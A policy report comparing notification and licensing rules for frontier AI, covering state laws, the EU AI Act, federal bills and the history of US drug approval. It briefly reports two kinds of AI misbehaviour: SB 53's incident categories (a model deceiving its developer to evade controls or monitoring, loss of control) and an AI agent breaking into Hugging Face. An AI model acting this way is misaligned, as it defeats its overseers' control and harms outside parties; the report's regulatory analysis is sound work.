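# Do notification duties for frontier AI tend to turn into licensing?

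## What separates a duty to notify from a duty to get permission?

A notification duty requires a firm to tell a public authority something, before it acts or after an event, but not to get the authority's consent. An approval rule, or licensing, forbids the firm to act until the authority consents. Governments use both kinds of rule for medicines, medical devices, pesticides and industrial chemicals, and they have begun to write rules for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. American state laws on these models lean towards notification. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey from the American Enterprise Institute, describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

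Critics of notification laws often predict that they will turn into licensing, and some supporters hope they will. In this report, "escalation" means a move from reporting or notice towards approval, and "de-escalation" means a move the other way. The word "escalation" is meant neutrally, since a rule can escalate for good reasons or bad ones.

A rule's label is a poor guide to whether it has turned from notification into licensing. The 1938 *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* let a company sell a new drug from the sixtieth day after filing if the government had not stepped in. Yet the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) own history, *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, describes that law as mandating "pre-market approval".

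### Five steps, three questions

Three questions do better than labels.

1. *Default on silence*: what may the firm do if the authority says nothing by the deadline?
2. *Burden of proof*: must the authority show that the product is dangerous, or must the firm show that it is safe?
3. *Standard of proof*: how strong does that showing have to be?

A rule moves closer to requiring permission when the firm can no longer proceed if the authority stays silent, when the burden of proof shifts from the authority to the firm, or when the firm needs stronger evidence to proceed (or the authority needs weaker evidence to object). These three criteria sort the common kinds of rule into five steps.

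The weakest duty is the **incident report**, which a firm makes after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. The product is already in use and stays in use if the authority doesn't respond. The firm must report accurately but doesn't have to prove that the product is safe. To have the product withdrawn, the authority needs a separate stop power (a power to block, suspend or recall) and must meet that power's standard of evidence. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act imposes such a reporting duty, though LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds its scope legally uncertain.

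Under **advance notice**, a firm files before sale or release and may then go ahead. The authority must justify stopping it.

**Notice-and-wait** adds a fixed period, after which the firm may proceed unless the authority has objected. For example, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), an American drug trial may begin thirty days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The burden of proof can fall on either side. One statute might require the authority to show danger before it objects, while another might let it object because it has too little information to judge. The 1938 drug law included the latter ground, so a company could proceed if the authority did not object, but it still bore the burden of proof.

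Under **clearance by comparison**, a firm must wait for explicit approval, but it can get that approval by showing that its product matches one the authority has already accepted. This route is closed to a product with no predecessor. Generic drugs are a familiar example. The text printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Rep. No. 98-857, Part 1* (1984) required the maker of a generic to show, among other things, that the proposed conditions of use had "been previously approved" for a listed drug.

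**Full approval** requires the firm to prove its case from scratch. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* bars companies from selling a new drug in the United States "unless an approval" is in effect. Since Congress passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, companies have had to use "adequate and well-controlled investigations" to show that a drug works.

A deadline for the authority to decide does not settle whether the firm may proceed if the authority misses it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* gives the FDA 180 days to send either an approval letter or a "complete response letter". If the FDA misses that deadline, the company still cannot sell the drug.

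Each step applies to a particular act rather than to a whole industry. A drug company must give notice and wait before it starts a trial, and it needs full approval before it can sell the drug. Steps can also apply together. The 1962 amendments that required approval also required companies to report on patients' experience after approval. So finding an incident-reporting duty alongside an approval rule is not evidence that one grew out of the other.

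### Sixty days without an answer

Suppose an AI developer files papers on a new model under a rule that mentions sixty days. The authority is short of staff, and sixty days pass without anyone opening the file. What may the developer do on day 61?

| Step | Position on day 61 | Who must prove what | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The model was in use before day 0 and stays in use | The authority must justify any recall | Whatever the stop power requires |
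| Advance notice | The developer could have released the model as soon as it filed | The authority must justify any block | Whatever the stop power requires |
| Notice-and-wait | The developer may now release | The authority had to object in time | Depends on the statute: from evidence of danger down to a lack of information |
| Clearance by comparison | The developer must keep waiting | The developer must show a match with an accepted model | Similarity |
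| Full approval | The developer must keep waiting | The developer must show that this model is acceptably safe | Usually the most demanding |

In every row, the developer has filed and the authority has not responded. The sharpest change is between notice-and-wait and clearance by comparison. Under notice-and-wait, a staff shortage weakens the rule, because developers can release models whose filings nobody has read. Under clearance by comparison, the same shortage makes the rule stricter, because developers cannot release models while they wait, and the wait has no time limit. A legislature that cuts the authority's budget therefore loosens the first regime and tightens the second without amending either.

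A single clause can turn a duty to notify into a duty to get permission. Under the drug-trial rules, most trials may start if the FDA stays silent for thirty days after the sponsor files an application. The sponsor files the same kind of application, and the FDA has the same thirty days, for trials that use an exception from informed consent, which exists for emergency research on patients who cannot agree to take part. But the Code of Federal Regulations provides that such a trial is "not permitted to proceed without the prior written authorization from FDA", so it cannot start if the FDA stays silent.

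Whether a developer needs permission depends on whether an official must act before release, not on what the law calls the requirement. If a legislature created an "AI licence" that took effect automatically on day 60, the developer could release on day 61 without an official's approval. But a developer would have to wait under a "registration" that took effect only when an official signed it.

An authority that can stop the clock whenever it wants more data, with no limit on how often, can hold a model back indefinitely, even under a rule written as notice-and-wait. The test therefore includes the burden and the standard of proof as well as the default.

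### Permits in legal theory

In *The Permit Power Revisited* (2016), the law professors Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl define a permit in administrative law by six elements. It must rest on a statute, come from an administrative agency, involve discretion, be open to review by a court, grant permission affirmatively, and cover an act that would otherwise be unlawful. Anything that meets all six is a permit "regardless of what it is called". A duty only to report incidents is not a permit under this definition, because the firm's activity was already lawful.

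Biber and Ruhl place permits on a spectrum. With a specific permit, the firm may not act until the agency has studied its case and agreed. With a general permit, the agency defines a class of activity in advance, and anyone in the class may act unless the agency withdraws the permission. Some general permits use a "notice of intent", under which the firm tells the agency what it plans and proceeds unless the agency moves to halt it. This is very close to the notice rules above, which explains why two people can disagree about whether the same rule is already a licence. According to a review in Jotwell, Biber and Ruhl's article responds to an earlier piece in which the law professor Richard Epstein attacked permitting as a "racket". Their reply is, in effect, that the word "permitting" covers too many different arrangements.

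Their account contains a reason to expect escalation and a reason to doubt it. A general permit keeps an activity under supervision, so the agency can later demand more information or look harder at a given project, which an exemption would not let it do. On this view, a light rule does make stricter regulation easier. But as an agency adds case-by-case review to a general permit, courts may begin to treat each decision as a formal order, which requires heavier procedure. They think this risk puts "some drag" on agencies that drift from general permits towards case-by-case permitting.

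They also recommend general permits for activities with a low risk of harm and little variation from case to case, specific permits for activities with high risk and high variation, and something in between for mixed cases. They allow exceptions, for instance where the cost of specific permits would burden small firms too heavily, or where political resistance would block any stricter rule. But they warn that political resistance can also push an agency into using general permits to lower its standards.

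### Screening the new, policing the old

Three decades earlier, Peter Huber (1983) drew a different distinction in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, between screening new products and policing existing ones. Screening requires a firm to get the government's permission before it starts, while policing, which Huber called standard setting, lets the firm operate without a rule until an agency sets one.

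A policing agency that cannot prove a hazard loses in court, whereas a screening agency can win by showing that it does not know whether the product is safe. Many products cannot be shown to be either acceptably safe or unacceptably dangerous, and screening keeps these off the market while policing allows them. Huber also pointed out that if the tests for a pesticide licence cost $20 million and the maker expects to earn $19 million, the maker will never submit the pesticide, however safe it is. Delay hurts firms under screening but helps them under policing.

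Huber's best example is a failed escalation by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, a policing agency. The agency was preparing a policy that would have required employers to prove that workplace exposure to substances that cause cancer in animals was safe, and its limit on benzene reflected the same thinking. In 1980 the Supreme Court returned the burden of proof to the agency, holding that it had to show a "significant risk". The case involved no licence or new statute.

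Two categories are too few, however. Huber classed the American law on new chemicals as screening, although at the time a manufacturer could proceed if the notice period ended without action. Notice-and-wait is a hybrid because the firm has to start the process, as with screening, but delay past the deadline disadvantages the authority.

Huber proposed a feedback loop that matters more for escalation. Officials set up a strict regime out of unfocused anxiety. The public infers from the strictness that the product must be dangerous and demands stricter rules, which a politically responsive agency supplies. Huber gave no count of how often this happens, so the loop is a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism.

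*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley, 2016) describes nearly the opposite failure. Agencies that must gather a lot of evidence before they regulate will wait for it, and meanwhile the young industry consolidates and gains political power. By the time the agencies can justify a rule, they may be unable to pass it. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle* (Sachs, 2011) also defends precaution against its critics, using the chemicals law as a working example. Notification duties address the problem Wansley describes by giving agencies the missing information early. An agency can still choose whether to use that information to police or to screen.

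### Approval that no statute requires

So far the test applies to legal text. Under informal approval, the law requires no permission, but firms cannot in practice proceed without it. When a statute is amended to require permission, the change is visible in the text, whereas informal approval has to be inferred from whether firms wait, what reason they give for waiting, and what happens to a firm that does not wait.

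President Trump's June 2026 order on AI disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Within two weeks the Commerce Department had applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and later that month OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concluded, "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." Dean Ball, a policy writer with very different politics, had already reached a similar view in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), and complained that nobody knew what a developer had to show. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that in October the government still had not published its framework.

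If these critics are right, developers who got no response had come to be expected to wait, the burden of proof had shifted to them, and the standard of proof was unknown. Under Biber and Ruhl's definition, a permit is authorized by statute and can be reviewed by a court. Informal approval can have the same effect as a permit without either safeguard.

Agencies can also soften a permission requirement through how they enforce it. Biber and Ruhl describe agencies that decline to prosecute people who act without permission, and some surface coal developers who received their required water permits only after they had acted.

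### Why the question divides people

Some critics see a duty to notify as a first step toward licensing, which they oppose as much for its effect on competition as for its bureaucracy. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* treats checks before release as a licensing scheme whose costs OpenAI and Anthropic can afford but a startup may not.

Others describe the same path with approval. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) starts with developers notifying the government of planned training runs. As models grow more capable, this notice "could eventually evolve into" a required risk assessment, and later into official preapproval of particular runs. Belfield describes a similar progression from sharing safety-test results to official authorisation of high-risk releases. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, the physicist Max Tegmark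 argued that developers should have to show an "FDA for AI" that they meet safety standards. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that such a regime would survive constitutional challenge in the United States, partly because the regime's procedures would protect aggrieved developers.

Another group wants disclosure instead of approval. According to SmarterX's summary, Ball's own proposal is to regulate AI companies rather than individual models. Each company would publish a safety framework, and government-certified auditors would check whether the company followed it. Belfield could accept most of this as a first phase, but Ball's proposal depends on legislatures stopping there and not responding to the next accident by requiring approval for models as well.

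## What must frontier AI developers report now, and which bills would add permission?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to report to the public or to an authority. None of these laws requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. After release, the European Commission can have a model taken off the market, while the three state laws provide only for fines.

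The Californian and European laws already apply to developers. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's first deadline falls on the same day, and its most demanding ones fall in 2028.

### California: publish first, report later

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a model as "frontier" if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who trains or starts training such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

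A large developer must publish a safety framework. The law lists the topics it must cover, such as how the company decides that a capability has become dangerous and how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs), but the company decides what to say about them. The company must then follow its framework by law. For example, if it writes that it will not release a model able to help build a biological weapon until certain safeguards work, it has set itself a condition of release, and the state's Attorney General can sue if it releases the model before they work. The company can loosen the condition if it publishes the new version of the framework and a justification within 30 days.

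A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new model. For smaller frontier developers, the report is little more than a fact sheet with the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Because developers can publish the report on release day, the requirement doesn't guarantee officials time to react before the model is released.

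A company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to issue a transparency report, because the law doesn't count internal use as release. But large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule". Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal for these summaries and incident reports.

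A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
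- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is "catastrophic" if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Deception is the only kind of event that a developer must report before anyone is harmed.

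SB 53's reporting duty leaves out a good deal. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). On a plain reading of the law, a break-in that injures nobody and causes moderate losses is reportable only if the model also deceived its own developer, not just the victim.

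The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but cannot be fined under it.

SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General block, delay or recall a model; they would need another law to do that. The office must review incident reports from developers and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

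### New York and Illinois: a filing that looks like a licence

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats most of California's definitions and reporting duties almost word for word. It shortens the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, counted from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. A second violation can cost $3 million. A developer that wants to depart from quarterly summaries on internal use needs the regulator's agreement in New York but only has to give notice in California.

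One section is worded as a permission requirement, like a licensing statute. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

The statement is a form of registration. It has to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The section provides no procedure for accepting or rejecting it, so the developer meets the condition by filing and paying, even if no one reads the filing or responds to it. The statement covers the company rather than a particular model and lasts two years unless the ownership or the information changes. A developer that operates without one faces a small penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any costs it owes.

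New York's requirements could become more demanding without a new statute, though. The regulator is a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office decides what the disclosure statement must contain, and it may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It would be hard to read this power to ask for more information as a power to refuse permission, and I expect a developer would challenge the office if it tried.

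Illinois went further on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It was the first state law to make developers hire outside auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act has the same 72-hour deadline and fines as New York's law, and from 2027 it requires a similar disclosure statement, which developers must renew every year.

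Starting in 2028, a large developer must each year hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company, and it may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and transparency requirements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

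Under Illinois's SB 315, the auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework required, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework can pass. The audit is yearly rather than before each release, and a bad result exposes the developer to embarrassment and perhaps a fine but doesn't block a release. To require approval, Illinois would have to make release conditional on a clean audit.

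### Europe: no approval, but a power of recall

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold for this group or the provider learns that it will. The provider may argue in the same filing that the model doesn't belong in the group.

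This notice can arrive while the model is still in training, well before any report the American states require. It resembles the first stage of Belfield's path to licensing, in which developers tell the government about planned training runs. But the provider can keep training and release the model without waiting for a reply.

Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The Commission has issued a template for the reports and states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The state laws have no direct counterpart to the duty to mitigate. California can fine a company for not following its own framework, while the Commission can also object that the company's precautions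 were inadequate.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information and access to a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it.

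Surprisingly, the Commission faces a more specific test for requesting mitigation measures than for the harsher step of requesting restriction, withdrawal or recall. It may request mitigation where its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. For restriction, withdrawal or recall, only the article's general condition applies, that the request be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts review such decisions for proportionality, which may narrow the gap in practice.

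Either way, the Commission has to act and justify itself, and a provider that hears nothing may go ahead. This is advance notice backed by a strong power to stop a release. That power can influence a launch even if it is never used, because a provider that fears a recall has reason to settle matters with the AI Office first. The Commission encourages this contact. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission page, describes technical dialogues with providers as the Commission's first tool of choice, with formal powers kept for cases where talking isn't enough.

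Staffing limits what the office can examine. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget.

| Law | Notice before release | Deadline after an incident | Maximum fine | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Public report, by release day at the latest | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation | None in the act |
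| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Public report, plus a company disclosure statement | 72 hours, or 24 | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the act |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Public report, plus a company disclosure statement | 72 hours, or 24 | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the act |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing the model will meet it | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | The Commission may request restriction, withdrawal or recall |

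### What legislators cut and what they added

The American laws grew out of a stricter bill that failed. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and would also have placed duties on computing providers and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year.

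Legislators narrowed SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes they made to address opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

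New York's bill lost weight too. Its original version allowed penalties of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and it required developers to give their safety protocols to the authorities. Legislators had also removed a duty to use outside evaluators after fierce opposition, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

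California's and New York's laws were weaker than their first drafts, but New York's law was stronger than California's, and Illinois's, signed last, was stronger still. New York added a shorter deadline, a registration requirement and a regulator with rulemaking power, and Illinois added the audits that California had dropped ten months earlier.

These additions produce more information and more checks on its accuracy, but they didn't change the answer to the day-61 question. Someone who expects licensing could fairly reply that an approval system would need auditors and agreed testing methods, and that Illinois is paying to create them. The same auditors would be equally useful to Dean Ball's plan, which relies on audits of companies so that governments needn't approve models.

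CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while those close to industry practice had passed. That counts against the idea that notice rules steadily turn into permission requirements. But the record covers only about two years, and nearly all of it predates the Hugging Face break-in. CSIS judged that the shutdown duty had "lost traction" because none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained it. But by July 30, Soares was reporting proposals from US lawmakers for developers to introduce an AI "kill switch".

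### What Congress is considering

Federal policy has swung more widely. CSIS notes that OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023. By December 2025, President Trump had created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then said the White House was studying an order under which models could be released only after they had been "proven safe". That would have been a full approval requirement, with the burden of proof on the developer. The order Trump issued in June instead made early government access voluntary.

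The bills and drafts that followed are still proposals, and they sit at different points between reporting and approval.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, stays closest to the existing laws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the government met that high standard, the developer could proceed. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has agreed to rewrite that wording.

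The FRONTIER Act dates from July, and its November revisions added corrective orders. If these orders can apply to a model's release, they would give federal officials a power to stop releases that no state regulator has under the three state laws. They would not require developers to get permission as long as developers may act first and officials have to decide to intervene.

Senator Mark Warner's bill would give the government 45 days of access to a model before release. A mandatory wait would be new in American AI law, but its effect depends on what power the government has over the release. If the developer may release the model after 45 days regardless of what the government finds, the bill amounts to long advance notice. If officials may object within the 45 days, it is a notice-and-wait rule. It requires approval only if the developer needs a favourable finding to release the model.

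It is also unclear whether the power to block models that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are discussing would require developers to get permission. A power that lapses unless officials use it by a deadline is very different from one that keeps every model off the market until officials lift the block. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline and can't be classified until its drafters decide what happens if the authority doesn't respond. Warner's bill and the senators' talks come closest to adding a permission requirement, but whether either does would depend on a single clause.

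A federal law could also loosen the rules. All three state laws let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that the state has recognised as at least roughly equivalent. Illinois will recognise a standard only if it also requires comparable independent audits. If Congress overrode the state laws outright, that condition would no longer apply, and developers could face a new federal power to stop their models but no audit requirement.

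### Notice as a planned first step

Many supporters of these laws have never presented reporting as the final step. In June 2025, the experts Newsom consulted after his veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules meant partly to supply the facts for later rules.

The argument starts from the fact that developers know far more about their models than governments do. Governments may therefore entrench the wrong requirements if they write detailed rules now, or act too late if they wait for proof. Disclosure can help because it is less burdensome than approval and lets legislators judge whether they need stricter rules. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly had made a related case for a government registry of large models. Cuéllar later co-led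 the California report.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, calls the law a "critical first step" and says it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". The next steps it proposes do not amount to licensing. It wants California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

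Bommasani and colleagues describe how incident reporting could lead away from licensing. Reports might show that existing regulators can handle a problem under their current powers, so the state would need new authority over AI only where gaps remained. Reporting could therefore lead to ordinary consumer protection as easily as to an approval agency.

One can also support disclosure without wanting stricter rules later. The American Enterprise Institute, which criticizes checks before release, defends transparency rules in *Regulating the Frontier*. Ball, who would stop at published frameworks and audits, sat on the advisory group for *Trust but Verify*. People who disagree about what should come next can support the same first law, which helps explain why SB 53 passed the California Senate 37–0.

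When legislators narrowed SB 53's definition of an incident, they also narrowed the evidence the law can generate, which weakens the plan. Developers don't have to report most near misses, which would be the most useful evidence. Transparency reports and the summaries on internal use fill part of the gap, but developers write both, and SB 53 doesn't require an audit of either. If little evidence arrives before the first disaster, legislators will write the next rule in response to that disaster, which the plan was meant to avoid.

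Critics can also draw on the California report, which warns that early design choices create lasting "path dependencies". The report gives this as a reason to build in safety early, but it applies equally to an office, a reporting portal and a body of auditors, all of which will exist when someone next proposes requiring approval.

The laws provide regular occasions for such a proposal. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions of who is covered. New York's regulator must report annually from 2028, and Illinois's from 2029, including any amendments they recommend. None of the three laws specifies what evidence would justify tightening or relaxing the rules.

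## How did notice before selling a drug become approval?

American drug law is the clearest example of notice turning into approval. Before 1938, a company could sell an ordinary medicine without notifying the federal government. From 1938 it had to file an application and wait 60 days, and from 1962 it had to wait until the government approved the drug.

The route was less direct than those dates suggest. The Senate had already voted for an approval rule in 1938. By 1960, FDA reviewers had found a way to hold a drug back for much longer than 60 days. And the 60-day rule had largely spared the United States the disaster that got the 1962 law passed.

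### Policing labels after sale

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned medicines with false labels or the wrong strength or purity. In Huber's terms, this was policing rather than screening, since companies filed nothing in advance. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) explains that the government had to prove that a label was false before it could take a drug off the market.

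The government often lost in court. After officials seized a worthless cancer remedy, the Supreme Court held that the law didn't cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress banned such claims in 1912, but only where the seller intended to defraud, so officials had to show that the seller knew the product was useless. A former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a diabetes treatment won his case even though the government showed the jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it.

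Cavers pointed out in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that officials also could not stop the sale of a lethal medicine if it met its own standard of strength and carried an accurate label.

Cavers, a law professor, had helped draft a replacement in 1933 at the request of Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, whose department then ran the FDA. Cavers thought licensing, if feasible, would protect consumers much better, but he judged it politically impossible and doubted the science was ready. The drafters' task was to give the existing policing agency better laws to enforce.

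Even that bill stalled for five years. Drug makers fought its rules on labels, and apple growers wanted courts to be able to review limits on insecticide residue. Newspapers barely covered the bill, and Cavers suspected they were worried about their advertising revenue. The FDA assembled an exhibit of harmful or useless products that the 1906 law allowed, including a radium tonic that killed its users slowly. A reporter called the exhibit the "American Chamber of Horrors", according to FDA's *1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, but it didn't break the deadlock. In June 1936, after both chambers had passed versions of the bill, the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise on whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police advertising.

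### Six gallons of elixir

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective new drug for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments.

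Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining supply, and they and others recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA had the authority to seize the drug because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no such authority.

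The deaths rescued the stalled bill and also led Congress to add a check before sale. Cavers noted that the disaster might well have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the earlier drafts. Those drafts would have given the FDA a proper reason to seize the elixir once it was on sale, but only a check before sale could have prevented the deaths.

Congress considered two versions. Senator Royal Copeland's bill prohibited a company from selling a new drug unless it had notice that the Secretary of Agriculture had found the drug "not unsafe for use". The Senate passed this approval rule without debate on May 5, 1938. The House preferred a notice-and-wait rule based on Representative Virgil Chapman's bill, and Congress enacted the House text in June.

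Some people in 1938 were therefore willing to go further than notice-and-wait. When Congress required approval in 1962, it returned to a position that one of its chambers had already taken.

### How reviewers stretched 60 days

The text of the 1938 act, which the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund (2018) reproduces, let the Secretary postpone the sixtieth-day deadline to as late as 180 days after filing. Before the deadline, and after offering the company a hearing, the Secretary had to refuse the application on any of four grounds:

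- the company had not done adequate safety tests;
- the tests showed that the drug was unsafe, or failed to show that it was safe;
- the company's manufacturing controls were inadequate;
- the Secretary had too little information to tell whether the drug was safe.

Once the application took effect, the burden of proof shifted to the Secretary, who could suspend it only after finding that new evidence showed the drug to be unsafe or that the application contained an untrue statement. Uncertainty about a drug's safety was enough to stop it before the deadline, but was not grounds for suspension afterwards. A reviewer with doubts therefore had a strong incentive to object in time.

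FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments* counts over 6,000 applications in the first nine years and 13,000 by 1962, an average of more than 500 a year. When Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the agency in August 1960, about a dozen medical officers were reviewing applications, some of them half-time. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey said that to avoid missing the 60-day deadline, someone would check on day 59 of every application that the agency had written to the company if there was any cause for concern. The agency usually wrote that the application was incomplete and listed the gaps. The company would then send more data and refile, which gave the agency another 60 days. Kelsey understood that the FDA had missed the deadline once.

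These letters had an advantage over formal refusals. Under the act, a company had a right to a hearing before an order refusing or suspending its application, and it could appeal the order afterward. A letter calling an application incomplete was not an order, so on the face of the statute it triggered neither right. Reviewers did hold themselves to being specific about what was missing, and Kelsey said it wasn't "sporting" to put a file aside and come up with an objection at the last minute.

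Companies also had to supply more evidence. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, cites reports that the drug maker Parke-Davis submitted, which ran to 27 pages for a new drug in 1938, 73 pages for another in 1948 and 430 pages for a third in 1958. Seidman uses these figures to illustrate the burden of the 1962 law, but all three reports came before it. The reports were also for different drugs, so they are only rough evidence of rising standards.

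The FDA had even begun to ask whether some drugs worked, although the act mentioned only safety. According to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, it sometimes expected proof of benefit for a drug against a deadly disease that doctors could already treat. It reasoned that a useless drug was unsafe if it took the place of a useful one. George Larrick, the FDA's commissioner, defended this approach before Congress in 1964. He argued that the agency had to weigh safety and benefit together for lifesaving drugs, because insulin and nitroglycerin would have failed a safety test that ignored their benefits. But Seidman notes that the FDA had no general power to require evidence of effectiveness.

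### Thalidomide, one deadline at a time

The William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide on September 12, 1960. The German firm Chemie Grünenthal had introduced the drug as a sedative, and it was soon on sale in more than 40 countries. Supervisors at the FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had worked there for six weeks, because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

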